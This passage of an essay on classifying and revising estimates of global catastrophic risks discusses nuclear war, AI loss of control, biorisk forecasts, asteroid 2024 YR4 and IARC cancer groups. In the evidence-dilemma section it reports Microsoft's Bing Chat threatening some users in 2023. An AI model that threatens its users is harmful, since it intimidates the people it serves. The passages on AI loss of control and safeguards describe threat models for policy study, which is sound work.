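The likelihood of nuclear war belongs mostly under uncertainty, since analysts know many ways a war could start but cannot defend precise odds. It belongs partly under ignorance if the National Academies are right that current analyses may well overlook the cause of the next nuclear conflict. Malicious AI spans several classes. Ordinary fraud is moving towards the risk class as records improve, AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure fall under uncertainty, and loss of control is close to ignorance. Malicious AI also involves ambiguity, because people disagree about whether a machine acting on its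 own should count as "malicious".

A weakness of the grid is that somebody has to choose the box. An official who wants to delay a safeguard can call a danger unknowable, and a campaigner can call the same danger well understood. Many statisticians would also reject the line between risk and uncertainty, because a person who must decide can always form a probability, as the imaginary panel did when it averaged two possible rates of nuclear war to get 30%. Stirling would presumably answer that the average hides the disagreement that matters. The grid helps in choosing a method of analysis, but not in deciding which threat should get money first.

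| Scheme | Sorts by | Nuclear war | Malicious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet pyramid | Worst possible harm | Top layer | Top layer |
| British register, 2026 | Likelihood and mainly domestic impact | War between other states: impact 4, likelihood 1–5%. Attack on the UK: unpublished | Off the grid, on separate lists |
| RAND's entries, 2024 | Consequence, likelihood and evidence, kept apart | Possible extinction, disputed odds, mixed evidence | Possible loss of human control, unknown odds, little evidence |
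| Stirling's grid | Kind of missing knowledge | Mostly uncertainty | From near risk to near ignorance |

### Threats without a number

When a classification scheme requires a number for each threat, the simplest way to handle a threat without one is to leave it out, as the Lancet Commission did with mirror life. This keeps invented figures off the list, but probably also leaves work on the threat without funding.

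When a threat cannot be quantified, assessors can assign it a default class. Some AI developers do this by applying strict safeguards to a model when their tests cannot show that it falls below a danger threshold. A high default is cautious, but it can be expensive if the tests are poor, because almost nothing will pass them. A low default costs less and puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. The default decides the outcome whenever the evidence is too weak to overturn it, so assessors should justify it as carefully as any estimate.

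Another option is to give the threat a class of its own. The World Health Organization's cancer agency keeps a group for substances it cannot classify, and the UK government keeps a separate list of chronic risks. This is the most honest of the three treatments because it neither hides the threat nor invents a score. The danger is that governments put off dealing with threats on the separate list. Ministers who plan from the main grid cannot weigh a flood against a loss of control over AI, and different officials may be responsible for each list.

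Whatever rule a panel uses, it should explain every omission. A threat might be missing from the British grid because it is too small to include, unsuited to scoring or too secret to publish, and these reasons call for very different reactions.

### Should uncertainty itself raise a threat's class?

Seth Baum, who worked on the detailed model of routes to nuclear war, argues that high uncertainty can be a reason to count something as a global catastrophic risk. *Risk & Decision Analysis*, a research page from his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, says such risks are hard to analyse because they are extremely severe, lack precedents and data, and are connected to one another. Because of these obstacles, a scheme that included only threats with demonstrated catastrophic potential would leave out the ones people understand least.

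Greater uncertainty about a disaster's death toll can raise the estimated chance that it would be globally catastrophic. Suppose that two possible disasters each have a central estimate of 10 million deaths. Researchers have studied one of them well and are 90% sure that the toll would lie between 1 million and 100 million. For the other, the 90% range runs from 100,000 to 1 billion. A panel calls a disaster globally catastrophic if it kills more than 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. If the errors follow a bell curve in powers of ten, the well-studied disaster has about a 0.1% chance of killing that many people and the poorly understood one about 6%, entirely because its range is wider.

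One objection is that this rewards ignorance. Researchers who narrowed the range for a real danger would lower its ranking, while a threat that nobody had examined would stay near the top. Anyone could also raise the ranking of a threat they personally fear by giving it a wide enough range. The 6% depends on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where there are no data, and the wider range also makes a very small disaster more likely.

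This objection is partly wrong. If research shows that a disaster would be milder than people feared, it should move to a lower class, which is a success for the research. The possibility of a milder outcome also does not cancel the possibility of a worse one when the purpose is to find threats that might be catastrophic. But the complaint about pet fears is serious. A panel can partly meet it by requiring a plausible mechanism, such as smoke from burning cities causing famine, before it takes uncertainty into account. Even then, uncertainty does not always raise a threat's class. If the central estimate were 2 billion deaths, a wider range would lower the chance that deaths exceed 800 million.

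Baum's argument is therefore a stronger reason to put a threat on the list than to rank it above better-known ones. When a 6% chance rests on ignorance, the least expensive response is often to learn more about the threat. Anthony Barrett, who also worked on the nuclear model, has developed a way to value research on catastrophic risks by how much it could improve later decisions.

### Recording severity, likelihood and evidence separately

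Most of these problems arise when assessors merge things they could have recorded separately. A panel could keep one entry for severity, one for likelihood within a stated period, and one for the evidence behind each. It could also assess events instead of whole technologies, so that AI fraud and AI-caused extinction get separate rows.

| Event | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
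| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 10 million deaths to billions | 1–5% before 2045 | Severity: good for blast, poor for famine. Likelihood: poor, from a survey |
| AI causes human extinction | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.4–3% by 2100 | Severity: fixed by the definition. Likelihood: poor, from forecasts made in 2022 |
| Criminals use AI for fraud | Unknown total losses | Already happening | Severity: poor. Likelihood: strong |

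Assessors could enter "no estimate" for a threat's likelihood, and this would not lower its severity rating. Weak evidence would not lower the likelihood rating either.

The drawback is that nobody can take in the result at a glance. The British grid has 25 boxes, while this scheme would have 270 combinations if it used five classes of severity, five of likelihood plus "no estimate", and three grades of evidence each for severity and likelihood. The scheme also gives no overall order. A panel can safely rank one threat above another only if the first is at least as severe and at least as likely over the same period, and the nuclear and AI rows above cover different periods. Ministers would have to decide how much extra severity makes up for a lower likelihood, and some would prefer to leave that to the experts. If the panel also publishes a ranking, it should state the weights it used, so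 that a minister who disagrees can change them and see which threats move.

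## Deciding how much evidence to require

A minister cannot decide from a threat's place in a table whether to act on it now or wait for better evidence. A government that acts on weak evidence will sometimes spend money, or even go to war, over dangers that do not exist, but if it waits for strong evidence, some warnings will come too late. Unless the evidence improves, a government can reduce false alarms only by accepting more late warnings, so it has to decide which mistake is worse.

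Emergency doctors need little evidence to treat someone as a possible heart attack patient, because sending home one real case is worse than treating many people who turn out to be well. Criminal courts require strong evidence to convict, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The philosopher Heather Douglas drew this comparison, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2024) applies it to AI.

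### When acting is worth the cost

The simplest rule is to act when:

probability × avoidable harm > cost of acting

Suppose screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost a government $200 million over ten years. Officials estimate a 1% chance that screening would prevent an attack in that time, and they expect such an attack to do $50 billion of damage. The expected saving is $500 million, so they should go ahead. Dividing the cost by the damage gives the break-even probability, 0.4%.

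Now suppose the officials know the probability only to within a factor of ten, so it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The expected saving is then between $50 million and $5 billion. The rule no longer gives a clear answer, because the break-even probability is inside the range. The answer would still be clear if screening cost $20 million, which is worth paying even at 0.1%, or $6 billion, which is too much even at 10%. Because officials may not need a better estimate, they should work out the break-even probability before paying for one.

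When officials do need one and cannot get it, they can average the estimates they have. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely to be right, the average is 3.7% and the expected saving is $1.85 billion. About 90% of that saving comes from the 10% figure. An official who is otherwise sure of 0.1% should still support screening if they give the 10% figure a one in thirty chance of being right. So the decision depends mainly on how likely officials think the highest estimate is to be right, and that estimate may have the least evidence behind it.

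Waiting for more evidence is also risky. Suppose a year of research would reveal which of the three figures is right. If the right figure is 0.1%, the officials would cancel the programme and avoid a net loss of $150 million. The chance of this is one in three, so the research is worth $50 million on average. But if the danger is spread evenly over the decade, starting a year late costs about $180 million in expected damage. The officials should therefore start screening and do the research at the same time. Waiting makes more sense when an action is hard to reverse or could itself do serious harm.

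### What rivals could do and what they were likely to do

In 1995 American intelligence agencies had to judge which countries might be able to hit North America with a missile by 2010. They understood the engineering well, but knew much less about what secretive governments intended and how much foreign help they would get. So they relied on their judgement that export controls would keep limiting the trade in missile technology, and that they would detect any long-range programme many years before deployment. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) predicted that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states.

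Congress disliked the answer and ordered reviews. The GAO, its auditor, objected in *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) that the agencies had expressed complete certainty despite gaps in their evidence. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led an independent panel, whose findings the agency released as *NIE 95-19* (1996). The panel thought the technical case against an early intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was even stronger than the agencies had claimed. China, with far more resources than North Korea, had needed over 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. But the panel criticised the analysts for not asking what would follow if a rival did something unexpected, since "the consequences of being wrong are very high". It recommended a permanent "red team" to look for faster routes to a missile threat.

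Two years later, a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, started from what a determined government could do. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) explains that the nine members deliberately extrapolated beyond the hard evidence because, they argued, analysts who kept to established facts had lagged two to eight years behind real missile programmes. They looked at what rivals were putting into their programmes, such as foreign technology and hurried construction, and assumed that rivals would hide as much as they could. They concluded that North Korea and Iran could each threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that American officials might not know of the decision for several of those years.

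The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. In a letter of 24 August 1998, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, they said they remained confident that the agencies could give the necessary warning. A week later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the agencies had not expected the third stage. According to Thielmann's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, the report and the launch together created the political pressure that ended the treaty limiting missile defences.

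When Thielmann checked the forecast in 2003, no emerging missile power had flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM, and he called the commission "spectacularly wrong". North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, 19 years after the report. The agencies' 1995 prediction therefore held for its full 15 years, although the agencies had been too confident in it.

The commission's forecast is harder to score because its five years began with a decision that nobody outside the rival government could observe, so no number of years without a missile could strictly refute it. The commission was right that North Korea wanted such a missile and could eventually build one. But most readers took the five years to have begun already, and on that reading the warning was early by more than a decade. Thielmann also describes how the agencies changed their standards in 1999. They gave more prominence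 to what "could" happen than to what was likely, and they counted a missile as a threat from its first test flight instead of when it was ready for use. Both changes made the danger look closer even if no rival was working any faster.

### The weapons Iraq no longer had

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The presidential WMD Commission, which investigated after the invasion, wrote in a letter with its 2005 report that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

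The agencies lacked recent information. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and few sources there, and a review published by the CIA found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998. Analysts therefore drew on Iraq's past behaviour. Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had also discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme far more advanced than any of them had thought, and they were determined not to miss another.

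The WMD Commission's *Case Study* accepts this history as a reasonable basis for a hypothesis. The mistake was that analysts grew more confident in the hypothesis until they wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that it meant to enrich uranium, because the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Yet their material and dimensions exactly matched those of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story.

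An army that needed rockets would have wanted the tubes with or without a nuclear programme, so by Bayes' theorem the purchase should have changed the estimate very little. If analysts treat a denial as a further sign of guilt, nothing the suspect says can lower their estimate.

The evidence on biological weapons was even weaker. Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. People inside the agencies developed serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. In the president's daily briefings, repeated reports from the same source looked like independent confirmation.

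American investigators later found that Iraq's work on enrichment had essentially ended in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. The commission mainly criticized the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence supported their judgments. It blamed poor methods and found no political pressure on the analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had apparently questioned no senior official outside the agencies. It also noted that the same managers, using the same methods, had written more cautious and accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. Poor methods alone therefore do not explain why the agencies suddenly became so certain in 2002.

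A modest chance that Iraq was hiding weapons was enough to justify sending inspectors, who would do little harm and bring back better evidence. A war would do far more harm, so it needed a much higher probability. An estimate that stated only that Iraq had the weapons could not help ministers see that the evidence might be good enough for inspections but not for an invasion.

### The war scare of 1983

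In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. American analysts then had to judge whether Soviet leaders had really feared an attack. They did not know what those leaders thought and admitted they were unsure how the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, made its decisions, so they reasoned from Soviet behaviour. Only some air units had raised their readiness, and each Soviet measure had an ordinary explanation. In two 1984 estimates, the analysts wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

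More evidence arrived in 1985, when Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had been working for Britain, escaped from Moscow. He described a KGB programme, begun in 1981, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. In 1990 a presidential advisory board finished a review of the affair. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the board's finding that the evidence had never supported such categorical conclusions, and that the president had received assessments that understated the risk. The board wanted analysts to set out several explanations in such cases and compare the risks of each. Jones, Blanton and Harper published the review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) after a 12-year effort to get it released, and they regard it as the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

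Later archival research suggests that NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer did not cause a Soviet war scare. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* draws on records from across the former Soviet bloc. East German and Czechoslovak officers treated the exercise as routine. The KGB's warning programme was still a research project, and its staff did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic business.

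The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that takes the scare seriously, concedes that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but argues that the confrontation made war by miscalculation more likely. In a CIA study that the Archive (2025) has since published, the analysts wrote that they did not know how much the scare reflected real fear. The 1984 analysts may therefore have been right about the Soviet leaders, but they were still overconfident, because they lacked the records that Miles used decades later.

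Reporting a danger can require much less evidence than responding to it. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert during the exercise but advised against raising the readiness of American forces because the evidence was insufficient. If he had reacted to every warning sign, Soviet commanders might have taken the American alert as proof of the attack they were watching for. The risk that a precaution could itself start a war counts against taking it. But it would have been safe to tell the president in 1984 that Soviet fears might be genuine.

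### Famous cases are not a fair sample

These three cases show how reasoning from thin evidence can go wrong, but not how often it does. Governments set up commissions after disasters and political rows, and rarely to study a correct estimate. If the agencies made 100 assessments and got 95 right, a historian who read only the inquiries into the other five would conclude that their methods always failed. The accurate Iraq estimates of 1998 to 2001 are much less well known than the mistaken one that followed.

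Successful warnings are also easy to mistake for false alarms. If a government acts on a warning and no attack comes, outsiders often cannot tell whether the government prevented one or nobody had planned one. Secrecy hides other cases, and Miles points out that so few nuclear episodes are known that reinterpreting one changes how we understand them all. People can cite the war scare to argue for acting early or Iraq to argue for waiting. To find out whether a standard of evidence is too low, researchers would need a list of all the assessments that used it, and no such list is public.

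### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the same choice in AI policy. AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. Governments that act early may commit to rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they have it.

How much evidence to require was the main argument over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from the bill's critics and from others who wanted more evidence first. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules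 based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

These critics have a good argument about costs. Companies and their customers start paying for a rule immediately, whereas the harm may never come. Lawmakers who don't know how a disaster would happen also can't be sure their rule would prevent it, so the rule may prevent little harm even if the danger is large. But requiring observed mass casualties as evidence means waiting until people have died. Evidence of lesser harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, has grown since 2024 but does not settle the question.

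Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies control so much of it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Harms that are hard to measure get less study. New systems can also work well until they fail catastrophically, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful flights. Rules that make companies disclose more would produce some of the missing evidence, so requiring evidence before passing them is self-defeating. Casper and colleagues want governments to pass such rules first, and they list 15 goals for them.

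They also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In language much like that of the letter about SB 1047, a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can use a demand for evidence to delay action, but not that AI critics are doing so. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties.

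Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a middle position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted governments to have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. In the meantime, they called for evaluations, incident reporting, research on marginal risk and other work to produce that evidence, and for a plan matching policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues find these proposals too vague to act on. They also complain that five authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

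Both groups want policies that produce evidence, and they differ mainly on how much evidence-gathering governments should make compulsory now. The decision rule favours compulsory reporting, because reporting costs far less than banning a model and so is worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm. Reporting still has a cost, which small developers would find hardest to bear.

### A low bar for extreme harm

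Price developed his argument from a 2023 paper with Matthew Connolly. Both were responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, the burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to ignore it. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. This figure needs a unit to apply to AI, because one in 10 million per model released is a very different standard from one in 10 million per century.

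The main objection is that people could then use tiny probabilities to forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. If a government values each life saved at $10 million, it would count the deaths of eight billion people as a loss of $80 quadrillion. Under the decision rule, a one in 10 million chance of that loss would justify spending up to $8 billion to remove the risk. Anyone could demand that much spending to guard against any new invention, and nobody could show that the true chance was one in 10 billion, which would justify only $8 million.

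Price accepts this as a reasonable point. He answers that governments have to rely on experts to separate serious warnings from fanciful ones, and that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second answer is stronger, since even the superforecasters' 0.4% is 40,000 times one in 10 million. But it makes the case for a low bar depend on survey figures that have little evidence behind them.

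The objection also has less force against Price's actual proposal, which is to set a low bar for taking a danger seriously. Studying a far-fetched risk requires much less sacrifice than banning a technology. A ban could also have its own small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, for instance by preventing an invention that would have stopped a pandemic. Anyone who supports a ban because of a tiny probability of disaster must also consider the tiny probability that the ban would contribute to one.

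## Revising estimates and classes as new data arrives

A government that acts on weak evidence also needs a way to change course when better evidence arrives. Astronomers and cancer researchers have published rules for doing this and have had to apply them in public. AI companies and international panels are still working out their rules.

### An asteroid that reached level 3

The Torino scale rates possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10 according to how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. Level 0 means the chance of a collision is effectively zero, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions. An asteroid reaches level 3 when it has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth and could cause local destruction. NASA's published definition of level 3 includes a forecast that new observations will most likely return the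 asteroid to level 0.

That forecast came true for asteroid 2024 YR4. Borzych (2025) reconstructed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, using some 900 emails and interviews with 36 specialists. A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid, about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Some of its possible orbits led to a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of impact rose for seven weeks and then collapsed in five days (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025).

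| Date of estimate | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

Astronomers cannot calculate exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years, so they work out a region containing every position that fits their observations. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth fills. While the estimate was still rising, the European Space Agency (ESA) explained that Earth fills a larger share as the region shrinks.

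Suppose the region is a line 1.3 million kilometres long and every position on it is equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is 1%. If better observations rule out two-thirds of the line but leave Earth inside, the chance rises to 3%. As further observations shorten the line, the chance keeps rising towards 100% if Earth remains inside, but drops to zero once Earth lies outside. The estimate can therefore rise in the early weeks whether the outcome will be a collision or a near miss.

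A sound estimate may be more likely to rise than to fall, but its average future value must equal its present value. An estimate of 1% might have a one-in-three chance of rising to 3% and a two-in-three chance of falling to zero, which averages 1%. If astronomers expect the average to be higher next month, they should raise the estimate now. The same test works for other threats. A panel that raises its estimate a little at nearly every review is probably underreacting to each piece of evidence.

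The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon followed the same pattern. It rose from 0.8% in February 2025 to 4.3% in June, when the asteroid was too faint to follow. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out a collision, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

### Coffee moves down a group

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. It calls them agents and has four groups:

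- Group 1: carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2A: probably carcinogenic
- Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic
- Group 3: not classifiable

IARC's experts consider studies of people, studies of animals, and evidence about how an agent acts in the body. According to *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019), either limited evidence from people or sufficient evidence from animals is enough for Group 2B. But if there is strong evidence that the mechanism behind the animal cancers does not operate in humans, the agent goes into Group 3.

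BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC*, a page from a Belgian research group, explains that IARC assesses whether an agent can cause cancer, regardless of how much of it people encounter. The groups therefore do not rank agents by how many cancers they cause, and a Group 1 chemical that hardly anyone is exposed to may do less harm than a common one in Group 2A.

IARC usually reviews an agent a second time because there is new evidence. It warns in its 2018 list, which Certifico reproduces, that significant new information might support a different classification. About every five years since 1984, IARC has convened an advisory group to recommend agents for review. Its secretariat then chooses which agents to review and selects independent experts, who meet to evaluate the evidence.

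IARC put coffee in Group 2B in 1991 because many studies of hospital patients had found more bladder cancer among coffee drinkers. Such studies can mislead, for instance if heavy coffee drinkers also smoke more. In June 2016, IARC (2016) announced the results of a new review by 23 scientists. New Food's *IARC downgrades the cancer risk of coffee* reports that they examined more than 1,000 studies, found the evidence inadequate and moved coffee to Group 3. Dana Loomis, an IARC official, explained in CURE's *Coffee not a carcinogen but may still be too hot to handle* that there were now many more studies and that their quality had improved.

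The scientists also put very hot drinks of any kind in Group 2A, because the heat may injure the throat. They had assessed the heat separately from the drink itself, so they could move the drink to a lower group while placing the heat in a higher one.

IARC moved coffee to Group 3 because the existing data did not allow a conclusion, according to PBS's *WHO says no conclusive evidence that coffee causes cancer*, and the move did not mean that coffee was safe. One weakness of the scheme is that coffee, with its thousand studies, now shares a group with agents that researchers have barely examined. Until 2019 IARC also had a Group 4, for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but in 2018 it held only one agent, compared with 501 in Group 3. Readers have to consult the full evaluation to learn whether scientists looked hard and found little or never looked.

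The International Agency for Research on Cancer kept coffee in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans," for 25 years. Setting an agenda for reviews every five years is reasonable for cancer research, where large studies of people take decades, but it would be far too slow for AI.

### Saying in advance how an estimate would change

A panel can prepare for new evidence by making conditional forecasts, which estimate how probable an event would be if something else happened first. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test.

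The test measures skill at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants had not expected AI to match the top team until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

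The two estimates also imply something about how likely the experts thought this result was. A forecaster's overall estimate is an average over the cases in which the condition is met and those in which it is not:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here *p* is the chance that AI reaches the test result, and *r* is the risk if it does not. Even if *r* were zero, *p* could not exceed 20%. Group medians do not have to satisfy this equation exactly, but a single forecaster who gave both numbers would have to consider the result fairly unlikely. Once AI reaches the result, *p* becomes 1 and the forecaster's estimate should be 1.5%.

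A later survey did not show this increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition of the event now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.

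The second panel had different members, who may have been less worried from the start. But the first panel may also have imagined the test result arriving after AI had advanced in many other ways. Because the result came early, without those advances, it may have been weaker evidence of danger than the first panel had assumed. So when a condition is met, assessors should ask for a fresh estimate instead of automatically adopting the conditional one.

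The second panel then received new evidence from a study by Active Site, a nonprofit, which had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster had expected 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

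A small reduction in the estimate was about right. The percentages correspond to roughly five successes in one group and four in the other. These counts are enough to reject the expected 27%, but too small to show that AI gave no help, and newer models may help more. The trial is also a reminder that a good score on a written test does not guarantee that a model can guide a beginner through hands-on work.

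The first panel had also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Officials can therefore prepare the response together with the revised estimate.

### Provisional classes for AI models

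AI developers often have to classify a model before anyone knows what it can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

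Both companies had made what policy researchers call if-then commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how these work: a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and commits to specific measures if a model reaches it. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. In the 2025 cases, the companies took these measures because they could not show that their models lacked the capability.

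A provisional class is sensible when a mistake could kill many people, but it may be hard to lower. To lower it, a company needs a test that can rule the capability out, and such tests get harder to design as models improve. A trial like Active Site's takes months, and the company may release a newer model before it ends. A provisional class could therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A company can guard against this by setting an expiry date and stating which results would make it confirm or withdraw the class. On that date it would have to justify keeping the class, but the safeguards should stay in place until it has decided.

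By 2026 more developers had adopted thresholds and safeguards. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes stronger protections at OpenAI and Anthropic and an updated framework at Google DeepMind that emphasises formal thresholds. It also reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons. This refusal rate does not measure what the model could do if someone got past the safeguard.

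Some governments require these frameworks, but they remain hard to compare or check, which makes their if-then commitments less useful. Mengesha and colleagues write that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. METR's November review of Anthropic, for example, left open whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold.

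### Yearly reports and probabilities from 2022

The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Its chapters describe what has changed since the previous edition. Two shorter "Key Updates" came out in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

The changes are easiest to follow where the report repeats a measurement, such as the length of programming tasks that AI agents can finish. Most of its judgements are in words, so readers can tell which way they have moved but not how far. The latest edition came out before the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, so a minister who relied on it alone would miss that rise.

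The Lancet Commission wants to update its work more regularly. Dockrill reports that it proposed a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health" to track the threats continually, and CSIS describes the plan as a rolling yearly review. The monitor could add each year's health data to the existing model for obesity or smoking, but it would have to question forecasters again about extinction from AI or nuclear war, because yearly health data contain almost no information about either.

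The commission's extinction probabilities came from the 2022 tournament, which ended the month before ChatGPT appeared. Age alone does not make an estimate outdated. For example, the tournament's nuclear specialists estimated an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. If the yearly risk is constant and nothing else has changed, four years without a catastrophe lower that estimate only to 7.6%.

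The AI estimates went out of date much faster, because much of what forecasters now know about AI dates from after 2022. They have seen models win gold at the mathematics Olympiad and match leading virologists on a difficult test, both earlier than most forecasters expected. They have also seen novices with AI do no better in a laboratory than novices without it. A new survey might therefore give a higher or a lower probability of extinction, and the commission could have found out which by repeating the question. Touzet and colleagues likewise recommend that developers update quantitative risk models with new evaluations, incidents and the results of attempts to break a system's defences.

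### A procedure for revising

A panel should label every estimate with the date the experts made it and the date their newest evidence appeared. If the Lancet Commission's 0.4% and 3% always carried the label "2022", readers could judge how much to trust those figures four years later.

The panel should then list its revision triggers, the observations that will require it to reconsider an estimate or a class. Listing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A good trigger is one that outsiders can verify and that is much more or much less likely if the danger is high than if it is low.

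Someone also has to watch for chances to collect new data. NASA's Goldstone radar could have measured 2024 YR4's orbit very precisely, but only until about 29 December 2024, just as the asteroid was reaching level 1. The astronomers who study asteroids' size and composition did not routinely follow the warning list, and they also missed some of their best chances to observe it. Borzych reports that NASA and its partners tested an automatic alert on another asteroid the following April.

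Reviews should happen both on fixed dates and after a trigger, because triggers only cover developments that the panel foresaw. In February 2025, a group of space agencies planned for both with the asteroid 2024 YR4. The asteroid had passed the thresholds for planning a deflection mission, but the agencies considered specific recommendations premature. They decided to reassess in late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, or earlier if the threat changed.

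The panel should have to justify lowering an estimate as carefully as raising it. An unexplained fall attracts less attention than a rise, and can take money away from a real danger without anyone objecting. When British officials moved nuclear miscalculation down a class in the risk register in 2026, readers could not tell whether the danger had fallen, the evidence had improved or the officials had changed their minds.

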